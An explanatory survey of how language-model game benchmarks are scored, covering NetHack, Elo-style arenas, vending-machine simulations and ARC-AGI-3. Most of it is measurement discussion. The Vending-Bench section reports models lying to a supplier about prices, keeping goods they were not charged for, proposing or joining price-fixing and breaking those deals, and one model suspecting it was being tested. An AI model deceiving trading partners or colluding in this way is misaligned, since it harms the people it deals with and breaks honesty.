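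The main weakness of averaging scores across unlike games is that the average hides which ability failed, and sometimes whether any ability failed at all. Google's interface repeatedly flagged TextWorld's harmless text as unsafe and returned no answer, so Paglieri and colleagues recorded 0% for both Gemini models on that game. This lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average from 25.20% over the other five games to 21.00% over all six. The scores for individual games are therefore much more useful than the overall ranking.

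### Results in 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 32.64%, but GPT-4o was too close behind for the difference to be meaningful. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged 6.65%.

Scores fell steeply on tasks that needed planning. No model solved any Boxoban or Quest level in MiniHack. In Crafter, agents could collect wood, make simple tools and fight, but they didn't learn to build a shelter against the monsters that come out at night. In corridor fights, agents often let themselves be cornered. All models did poorly on NetHack. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that the team could afford to run only on this game, had the best average, 1.57%. The best single run reached only the third dungeon level.

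Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, since several models could correctly describe dangers that they then walked into.

### Text and images

Paglieri and colleagues also tested seven models with images. Each model received an image of the current state along with the text description, while the earlier history stayed in text. They left out TextWorld because it has no images.

The published averages for the two formats aren't directly comparable because the text average covers six games and the image average covers five. The table uses the same five games for both.

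| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6% | 14.9% |

Five of the seven models did worse with images. The drops for GPT-4o and the two Llama models are far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences, including Claude's gain, could be. The correction matters most for the Gemini models. Nearly all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's apparent gain from images, almost five points in the published averages, comes from no longer counting its zero on TextWorld.

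The drops are surprising because the models still had the text, and a player confused by the picture could have ignored it. The exception is NetHack, where the picture replaced the map made of keyboard characters, but scores there were so close to zero in both formats that the replacement can't account for the overall result.

One possible explanation was that the models' training data contained few simple tile graphics like Crafter's. Paglieri and colleagues tested this by redrawing Crafter with Minecraft's three-dimensional graphics, which are common online. Six of the seven models scored lower than with the original tiles, so unfamiliar graphics were probably not the problem. The researchers suggest that developers had trained these models mostly to describe pictures rather than act on them. They also note that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to operate a computer from screenshots,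 which might be why it did better.

These models are two years old, so their trouble with images is weak evidence about current ones. Text input is still common, however. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) compares several agents on ARC-AGI-3, only one of which used images. The others received each board as a grid of text characters, which also lets an agent analyse the board with code.

### NetHack in 2026

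NetHack is the BALROG game with the most room left for improvement, though scores on it have risen considerably. Fox and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra had the best NetHack episode on BALROG's leaderboard, at 20.61%. This was the best of five episodes, so it isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's average of 1.57%, but no 2024 model had a run close to it.

Agents that don't follow BALROG's standard set-up have made more progress. Fox and colleagues gave each model a coding agent's tools and a complete log of the game, which it could search with short programs instead of relying on its last 16 observations. The best first attempt with GPT-5.6 scored 25.66%. They then let each agent play five games in a row from the same random seed and keep its log between games, so it could learn from its earlier deaths. One agent reached 40.8% this way.

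The best of five games can't be worse than the first, so a rise in the best score doesn't by itself show learning. A comparison with the same coding agent without the log is better evidence. With GPT-5.6, the best of five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

Another change is to stop requiring the model to choose every move. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) introduces 78 small programs for NetHack, such as "explore" and "fight_melee", that each carry out a series of moves. The paper tests 14 models, many of them small, on BALROG's NetHack measure. Average progress rose from 0.69% when the models chose single moves to 1.98% when they chose among the programs, and the average cost of a game fell from $4.35 to $0.59.

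The effect was larger for GPT-5, a stronger model, which reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of games with single moves and in 84% with the programs. Its success rate on seven MiniHack tasks rose by an average of 55 percentage points. On one of these tasks, where the player has to find a wand and use it in a fight, the success rate rose from 28% to 97%.

This suggests that GPT-5's plans were often roughly right, but that it failed to carry them out when it had to steer the character one step at a time. However, BALROG is meant to test navigation and exploration, among other abilities, and Cupiał and colleagues had programmed much of both, so the higher scores are partly due to their code. On the hardest MiniHack quest, which also requires planning, GPT-5 succeeded only 25% of the time with the programs and never without them.

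A fixed set of programs also can't cover every situation. In one game, a guard demanded that GPT-5's character drop its gold, and none of the programs could do that. In a version that allowed both programs and single moves, the model tried several programs without success, then used single moves to drop the gold and walk out, and went back to using "explore". Across the 14 models, agents with both options made 95% as much progress as those with programs alone, at a little over twice the cost.

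In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The win took 37,140 game turns on a public server and came on the model's third attempt. The model built the entire harness itself, including helper programs for the tedious parts and files for its notes. It played under what Kenny calls open-book conditions, which included access to the game's source code.

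A win counts as 100% on BALROG's scale, while the same model's best leaderboard episode scored 20.61%. The leaderboard agent has no tools and a memory of 16 observations, so its score measures the model's performance under those restrictions, not the most it can do. One win in three attempts doesn't show that the model can win reliably.

### Later suites

Later tests differ from earlier ones in the length of their games, their measures of success, the role of practice and the treatment of time.

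The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* uses 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. They resemble TextWorld games but are far longer. BALROG's Cooking Game allows 80 steps, while an Infocom game can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of precise actions. The model plays in a single session without outside tools, so it has to use a long game history by itself. TextQuests therefore tests the model itself more directly than a NetHack run with helper programs does, but it is less like the way people now use agents. It also lacks one of BALROG's protections, because the adventures have fixed stories and a model that remembered a walkthrough could apply it directly.

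SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, scores models by how often they win Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player fights up through a tower, and its sequel. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Only months earlier, they could barely win at all. Because the difficulty is adjustable, a count of wins can distinguish between weak models and between strong ones, without partial credit for unfinished games. The result is also easier to interpret than a NetHack score based on human players' chances of winning.

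Epoch AI has also built a test on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game, to see whether models improve with practice. An agent plays ten times and keeps its own notes, and its score is the number of objectives it completes out of 21. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all stayed well below an expert human's 20. The models seemed to struggle to draw useful lessons from their own games, so the researchers gave them a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. This added just 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was only part of the problem. All three models have since had stronger successors.

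All of these games pause while the model thinks. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* instead has models play each other at StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game. None of them played above a beginner's level over 171 matches. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking.

Long reasoning, which greatly raised scores on the grid puzzles, can therefore hurt performance here. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 of its 18 matches at medium effort and 11 at the highest setting, though a difference of two matches could easily be luck. The newer Astra won 14 matches at low effort and all 18 at its highest effort, even though it acted only about half as often per minute at the highest effort.

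## Games against opponents and open-ended simulations

A model that wins all 18 of its StarCraft matches against the other models in a test might win half as many against stronger rivals. Scores in such tests therefore need to account for the opponents' strength. In other simulations, a model must earn as much money or produce as many goods as it can. These tasks have no point at which they are complete, and their scores are running totals.

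### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

The usual score for games against opponents is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the expected score of player A against player B is

E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

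where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are their ratings. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player who is 400 points ahead has one of 0.91. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating, and 32 is a common choice.

New players start with a rating of 1500, according to RTS Arena's *About Elo Ratings*. Suppose player A has that rating and plays B, who is rated 1700. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>0.5</sup>) = 0.24. If A wins, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, to 1524, and B's falls to 1676. If A loses, as expected, its rating falls by only about 8 points.

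Updating after every match suits people, whose skill changes over time. A model with fixed weights doesn't get better between matches, so it makes more sense to use all the results at once. The Bradley-Terry model does this. It gives each player *i* a strength γ<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γ<sub>i</sub> / (γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>)

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Setting R = 400 log<sub>10</sub> γ puts the strengths on the Elo scale and turns this equation into the Elo formula above.

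### Why a rating depends on the pool

Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the choice of zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI's o3, for example, has had very different ratings on different scales. In 2025, Chessdom reported an estimated human chess rating of 1686 for it. In an early-2026 chess tournament on Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind, its rating was 1009 because the organisers had set the weakest model's rating to 0. By November 2026, it had a rating of 164.5 on the same platform's combined scale for ten games.

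The choice of opponents can also change the rating gaps between models and even their order. Suppose two models, X and Y, each win half of their matches against each other. If they are the only players, their ratings are equal. Now add a weak model, Z, which loses 90% of its matches to X but only 60% to Y. If every pair plays equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts X about 77 points above Y and predicts that X will beat Y 61% of the time, although the true rate is 50%. Bradley-Terry uses a single rating to describe a player's strength against everyone, so X's better record against Z also raises its predicted chance of beating Y.

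### Game Arena

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's first three games. In Werewolf, eight players discuss and vote on whom to eliminate, while two of them secretly work against the rest.

| Game | Amount of play | After an illegal or unreadable move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 games per pair of models | three retries, then the model loses the game | Bradley-Terry rating |
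| Poker (two players) | 20,000 hands per pair | one retry, then the model checks or folds | chips won per 100 hands |
| Werewolf | about 31,500 games in total | retries, then the model forfeits its turn | rating that separates skill in each role |

The models playing chess get the position and the moves so far as text, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the software reports only that the move is invalid. Weak models such as DeepSeek V3.2 regularly needed more than five retries to finish a game, mostly late in the game, while the best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2. The chess rating therefore partly measures how well a model keeps track of the board, which is part of playing chess from text but not what people usually mean by strategy.

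Luck is the main difficulty in measuring how well models play poker. Each pair of models plays every series of 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards, so that neither benefits from better cards overall. Even after 180,000 hands, the 95% confidence interval for Grok 4's winnings ran from 15 to 39 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand).

Grok 4 came third of ten, with an average of 27, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, by far the weakest player, and large wins like this accounted for its high average. Grok 4 would probably have ranked lower without weak opponents in the pool.

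The poker set-up lets models adapt to each other, because within a series each model sees the full history of earlier hands, including its opponent's cards. But a model that plays one sound strategy throughout can also win, and the prompt recommends such a strategy as the default. A model can therefore score well while adapting very little.

Rankings differed a great deal between games, so these results show little sign of one general ability to play games well. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom in chess but made a solid profit at poker.

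By November 2026, Game Arena had ten games, including checkers, bargaining and a word-association game for teams. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) reports on 147,015 matches among 39 models. The maximum number of matches per pair ranges from 40 to 200, depending on the game, but the software stops scheduling a pair once it is clear which model is stronger. The average chess pair played about 12 games instead of 40. Stopping early cut the cost by around 60%, to $1.4 million.

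| Model | Combined rating, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 |
| GPT-6 Luna (last of 39) | 78 |

Carbon, the best model, leads second-placed Argon by 63 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 59%. It leads Luna by 346 points, which corresponds to 88%. Its advantage over Argon is modest, but the large number of matches makes it statistically clear.

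GPT-5.5 led an earlier version of this table with 311 points, before 16 newer models were added. Its fall to 284 may be due to the new opponents, but eight of the original 23 models also got an updated harness between versions, which could have contributed.

The combined rating gives every game equal weight and, like BALROG's average, hides differences in what models are good at. In the earlier table, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within four points of each other. Opus 5 won their matchups in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining.

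### TextArena

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 74 text-based games at publication. Some are single-player puzzles, but most are for two or more players. The collection had passed 100 games by August 2026, according to *Skill Issue* (2026), and it supplied the software for *MINDGAMES* (2026), a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference.

TextArena lets anyone enter a model, and people can play too. In its first months it rated 283 models, 64 of which the organisers hosted themselves. It uses TrueSkill, a rating system that tracks an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. New entrants start with a skill estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3, and TrueSkill updates both after every match. Unlike plain Elo, TrueSkill can also handle teams and games with many players.

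All human players share one entry on the leaderboard, "Humanity". This ties the ratings loosely to human ability, because that entry's rating depends on who happens to visit the site.

Guertler and colleagues argue that relative scores will stay useful longer than absolute ones. Researchers may run out of questions that are hard enough for the best models, but a contest can rank players as long as they differ in skill. This is mostly right, but the approach has two weaknesses. Some games can be played perfectly, and once models do so, more matches won't separate them. In checkers, for example, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and in Four in a Row the first player can force a win. A ranking also only compares players with each other, so even the top model may play badly.

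As with the chess retries, some losses in TextArena have little to do with strategy. Guertler and colleagues mention reasoning models that sometimes revealed their own cards or secret roles. The site's scores for skills such as bluffing and persuasion need particular caution. The designers tag each game with up to five skills, and a model's "bluffing" score is a weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag, with no check on whether the model bluffed. Game Arena's skill profiles have the same weakness, although 15 outside researchers judged which skills each game requires.

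### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores models in money, which seems more absolute than a rating. A model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may try to cheat the model or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

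The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and unsold stock does not count. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model stays coherent over a run this long.

Backlund and Petersson's original *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running a simulated vending machine business, couldn't get its goods into the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced by email that the business was closing. When charges continued, it sent another email with the subject "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". A small practical problem had led the model to a false belief about its whole situation, and it based all its later actions on that belief.

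Results have improved greatly since then. The figures in the table come from Andon Labs, except the two for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which date from mid-November and come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
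| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These are averages of only five or six runs per model, and runs of the same model can differ widely. Andon Labs gives averages of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Opus 5 and $10,937 ± $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so their order could easily be due to chance. More runs would make the averages more reliable but are expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that one simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

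Dollar scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the best model's average, but no person has shown this by playing. A simple program can also serve as a baseline. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents restock a network of vending machines, found that four of five language-model agents did worse than fixed inventory rules.

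Models now differ in more than their ability to stay coherent. Andon Labs finds that the leaders work at a steady rate all year and also get good prices. Fable 5.2, by contrast, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also suspected that it was being tested, which may have made it more cautious. A low balance alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause was poor memory, poor bargaining or reluctance to take risks.

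Models can reach a high balance through dishonesty. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying another $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't been charged for. The instructions encourage this to some extent because they say that only the bank balance counts. But according to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra earned more than either model without ever lying.

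### Lucky runs and rival sellers

A score without a ceiling is sensitive to rare successes. Suppose one model ends four runs with $5,000 and a fifth, after finding an unusually generous supplier, with $45,000. Its average is $13,000, higher than that of a model that ends every run with $11,000. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five results and takes the fifth root, is about $7,800 for the first model and $11,000 for the second. Andon Labs' leaderboard lets readers switch between the two averages. Someone choosing a model to run a real business would probably care more about the geometric mean.

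Compound growth makes this worse. Money that grows by 1% a day multiplies 38-fold in a year, but at 1.2% it multiplies 78-fold, so a small early advantage can double the final score. The limited demand at a single vending machine reduces this effect.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, so a model's earnings depend on which rivals it faces, just as a rating does. Over four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, all less than they made alone. Grok had earned more than Opus alone but finished slightly behind it here.

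The Arena can also reveal behaviour that a solo test can't. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games. Opus 5.5, which was less profitable, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

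Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a version with real customers in which models invent their own businesses and compete for actual profit. Early entries include Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. A few weak businesses prove little, but they are a reminder that simulated customers buy according to a formula.

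### The Factorio Learning Environment

Factorio is a video game about building automated factories. The player mines ore, smelts it and feeds it to machines, whose products go into further machines. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) has models play by writing programs. In one of its two settings, open play, the model builds the largest factory it can on a newly generated map, and its score grows with the value of everything the factory produces. Factories can range from a few hand-fed machines to systems that process millions of units per second.

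Factories can make the parts for their own expansion, so compounding matters far more here than in Vending-Bench. An agent that automates one important product early can outproduce a more careful agent many times over. Total output fairly measures what an agent achieved, but it exaggerates differences in skill.

The models of early 2025 scored at the low end in open play. Some discovered electric drills, which sped up their growth, but the models failed to automate more complex products such as electronic circuits. Hopkins and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to weak spatial reasoning and poor error analysis. They identified these causes partly through the other setting, lab play, which consists of 24 set tasks with fixed resources. Each task has a defined goal, so researchers can see which step an agent cannot complete, whereas a low total in open play shows only that the factory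 stayed small.

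## Unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation made 135 new games for ARC-AGI-3, and players get neither the rules nor the goal. By contrast, a model that plays NetHack or runs a simulated vending machine starts with a fair idea of what to do, because the prompt explains the task and the training data probably contains advice about it.

### What the player sees

Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. After every action, the player sees the new state of the grid, or a short series of states if something moves across it. A game has up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. The player knows which ones are available but isn't told what they do. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

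Each game has at least six levels, and some of the public games have nine or ten. The first level is a tutorial, so easy that random key presses sometimes solve it. Later levels add new rules and combine them with the earlier ones. The designers avoided games that had only one rule and simply got bigger. Because a title could give away the goal, they also keep the games' titles secret and refer to each game by a four-character code.

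In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another applies paint with it. The player has to reproduce a pattern shown at the top left. This takes all four of the abilities that the *ARC-AGI-3* report sets out to test:

- **Exploration.** The player tries the keys and watches what each one does.
- **Modelling.** The player works out that the container's direction determines where the paint goes.
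- **Goal-setting.** Nobody says that the pattern in the corner is a target, so the player has to guess it.
- **Planning.** The player finds a sequence of turns and pours that produces the pattern, and changes it if something goes wrong.

### Building new games

ARC Prize set up its own game studio and wrote a game engine in Python, because the commercial engine Unity was too slow to work with. The developers often found it harder to think of new games than to program them. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set.

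The studio checked whether two of its games differed enough by comparing the programs that solve them. If one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

This test is lenient. Suppose each of two games needs a 200-line solution. The pair fails only if a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, which means the second game adds nothing to the first. Two games that shared 80% of their solutions would need about 240 lines together, so they would pass. The test catches near-duplicates but does not show that every game requires a new idea.

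The studio also wanted to rule out winning by luck. Its software played the games at random for up to a million moves, to confirm that random play could not beat any level after the tutorial. Other software mapped the states a player could reach in a level and the actions connecting them, then used this map to estimate a random player's chance of winning. The studio accepted a level only if that chance was no higher than 1 in 10,000. It seems to have exempted tutorials, because the report gives the chance for the first level of one public game, ls20, as exactly 1 in 355.

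These checks don't rule out winning by systematic search, which is far more effective than random play. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a preview competition with three hidden games. The winner, a small neural network from Tufa Labs, learned to predict which actions would change the picture, concentrated on those, and scored 12.58%. The runner-up kept a map of the states it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, which is one reason ARC-AGI-3's score depends on how many actions a player uses.

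### Trials with people

The designers tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each person attended a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Participants got the same short prompt and list of actions as the models, and nobody told them that the games were for testing AI. They could try each game once. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

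Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them independently completed every level. Games that failed went back to their developers for revision. This threshold allows quite hard games, since a game that only one person in ten could solve would still meet it about 26% of the time.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, although it reports 458 participants rather than 486. All ten people who tested the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Across all 25 games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize designed the public games to be easier than the 110 others, so the completion rate on the other games may well be lower.

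ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that each game was solved by some of the testers, not that a typical person could solve them all.

### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that people took. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes without lowering its score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes the calculation:

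1. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The baseline, *h*, is the median. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the slower of the two in the middle, for example third place out of four.
2. If the agent completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is S = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1.15. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0.
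3. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
4. The game score can't exceed the combined weight of the completed levels divided by the weight of all levels.

For a game with *n* levels of which the agent completes the first *k*, this gives

game score = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1 × S<sub>1</sub> + 2 × S<sub>2</sub> + … + *n* × S<sub>*n*</sub>) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) )

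The final score is the plain average over all games.

In a hypothetical game with five levels, the number ARC Prize uses in its examples, the level baselines are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. The agent completes the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth.

| Level | Baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
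| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 2.25 |

The game score is 2.25 / 15, or 15%. This is below the limit for completing three levels, which is 6 / 15, or 40%, so the limit does not change the score. The agent completed 60% of the levels, but these carry only 40% of the weight, and its wasted moves on levels 2 and 3 reduce its score from 40% to 15%.

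ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In the game vc33, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than five, so a single total would mostly measure performance on the sixth. The rising weights reduce the credit for early levels, which an agent might complete by luck. The 1.15 maximum limits the effect of shortcuts. Without it, an agent that found a two-action shortcut through a 20-action level would score 100 instead of 1.15.

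The published rules are inconsistent about this maximum. The text of the technical report caps a level score at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio *h* / *a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 132%. If an agent is far ahead of the baseline on the first four of five levels and takes twice the baseline on the last, it would score 85% by the text and 96.5% by the formula. ARC Prize's online rules also cap a level score at 115%, so that is probably the intended limit.

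### The action limit

Testing an expensive model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, this hardly affects scores, because an agent that needed more than five times the baseline would score less than 4% on the level.

That is true of the level itself, but the agent also misses the later ones. An agent might need 60 actions to understand a first level with a baseline of 10, then match the baseline on the remaining four levels. It would score 93.5% without the limit and zero with it. The limit is therefore harmless only if agents that are slow on the first level are also slow on later ones.

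### Is the baseline too strict?

The baseline was stricter at launch. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that ARC Prize used the second-best of ten testers as the baseline and capped each level score at 1.0. To score 100%, a model had to match that tester's performance on every level of every game.

In April, ARC Prize moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median and raised the score cap from 1.0 to 1.15. It had found a level in which an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible, however well the person played afterwards. If the second-best player had been lucky, the baseline was unfairly hard for everyone else. The 1.0 cap had also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

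Some of the original objection still applies, because the median includes only people who completed the level. Of the 14 people who played bp35, two completed its last level, so the baseline for that level is the slower of their two results. The 12 who dropped out don't affect the baseline, but a model that fails to complete a level scores zero on it.

ARC Prize replies that its testers were ordinary people, not selected for any special skill, who were seeing the games for the first time. It also argues that the median reflects normal competent play rather than a record performance. These are fair points, and someone who never completes a level has no action count to include. These arguments justify using the baseline as a target for models, but not as a measure of how well people do on average.

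OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, based on the official records of people's games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure because it makes its models look better. However, the estimate is plausible because people completed 42% of their attempts on the public games and earned partial credit on many of the others.

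At launch, ARC Prize said that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best models scored below 1%. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the models' figure is an efficiency score, RHAE. The average tester's RHAE is an estimated 48%. The gap between humans and models was still enormous, but a model could outscore the average tester with well under 100%.

### Is squaring too harsh?

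Squaring heavily penalizes moderate inefficiency. A player who takes 1.5 times the baseline scores 44% on that level, and one who takes twice the baseline scores 25%. Many people who solve a game would lose a lot of credit this way.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give 50% to a player who needed twice as many actions, which it considers too generous. It wants the score to separate agents that play almost as efficiently as people from those that succeed by trying everything. The approach comes from robotics, where robots score higher on a common navigation measure if they reach their destination by a short path. That measure uses the plain ratio, and ARC Prize added the squaring.

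The larger drawback of squaring is that it makes middling scores hard to interpret. An agent that completes all five levels of a game with 2.2 times the baseline scores about 20%. So does an agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels and never completes the third. The first agent has worked out the whole game, but the second may have misunderstood it. When comparing models with scores in this range, it helps to also look at how many levels each one completed.

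The very low scores at launch reflect how little of the games the models completed, rather than the squaring in the scoring formula. In a game with six levels, the tutorial carries 1/21 of the weight, or 4.8%. A model would score about 0.5% if it matched the baseline on the tutorial in one game out of ten and completed nothing else. It would score about the same if it completed only the tutorial in every game, using three times the baseline number of actions.

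### Scores since March 2026

The scores below are for the 55 semi-private games and come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives all models the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes a model writes.

| Reported | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
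| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Progress was slow at first. After the launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, both below Opus 4.6. Most of the rise then came in about two months. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol had two weeks earlier, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, so it may score higher at maximum effort.

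GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was the first score in the table to exceed OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The comparison probably understates Astra's lead, since the estimate appears to be for the easier public games. The December scores that Faisal reports are higher still. Tufa Labs won the 2026 offline competition for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

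Astra scored higher and cost less to test at maximum reasoning effort (62.7%, about $26,000) than at medium effort (38.6%, about $48,000), probably because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves. Oddly, Astra did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). When it couldn't reason privately, it may have written more of its thinking into its replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

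### Why published scores differ

Sources disagree about some of these results. The differences between launch scores are tiny in absolute terms but large relative to the scores. The technical report gives 0.50% for the best model at launch, while Zeng, Wang and colleagues give 0.51% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, probably because of rounding.

The April rule change can produce larger differences. ARC Prize says that it raised scores by about half a percentage point. That increase hardly matters for a person who scores 50%, but it is as much as the best model's entire score at launch, so a model's March score and its recalculated score can differ by a factor of two or more. ARC Prize also released new versions of many public games with the change. In June, it updated its prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models reacted to the original differently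 from other models, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

For recent models, the biggest score differences come from the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accurately reports a score of 99.9%, but that score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves a model's private reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *Results* lists each model's best score from either harness. It gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 97.72%, compared with 81.2% in the Standard harness.

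Claude Fable 5 has no official score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's terms required the company to retain the test data, and ARC Prize refused to expose its secret games.

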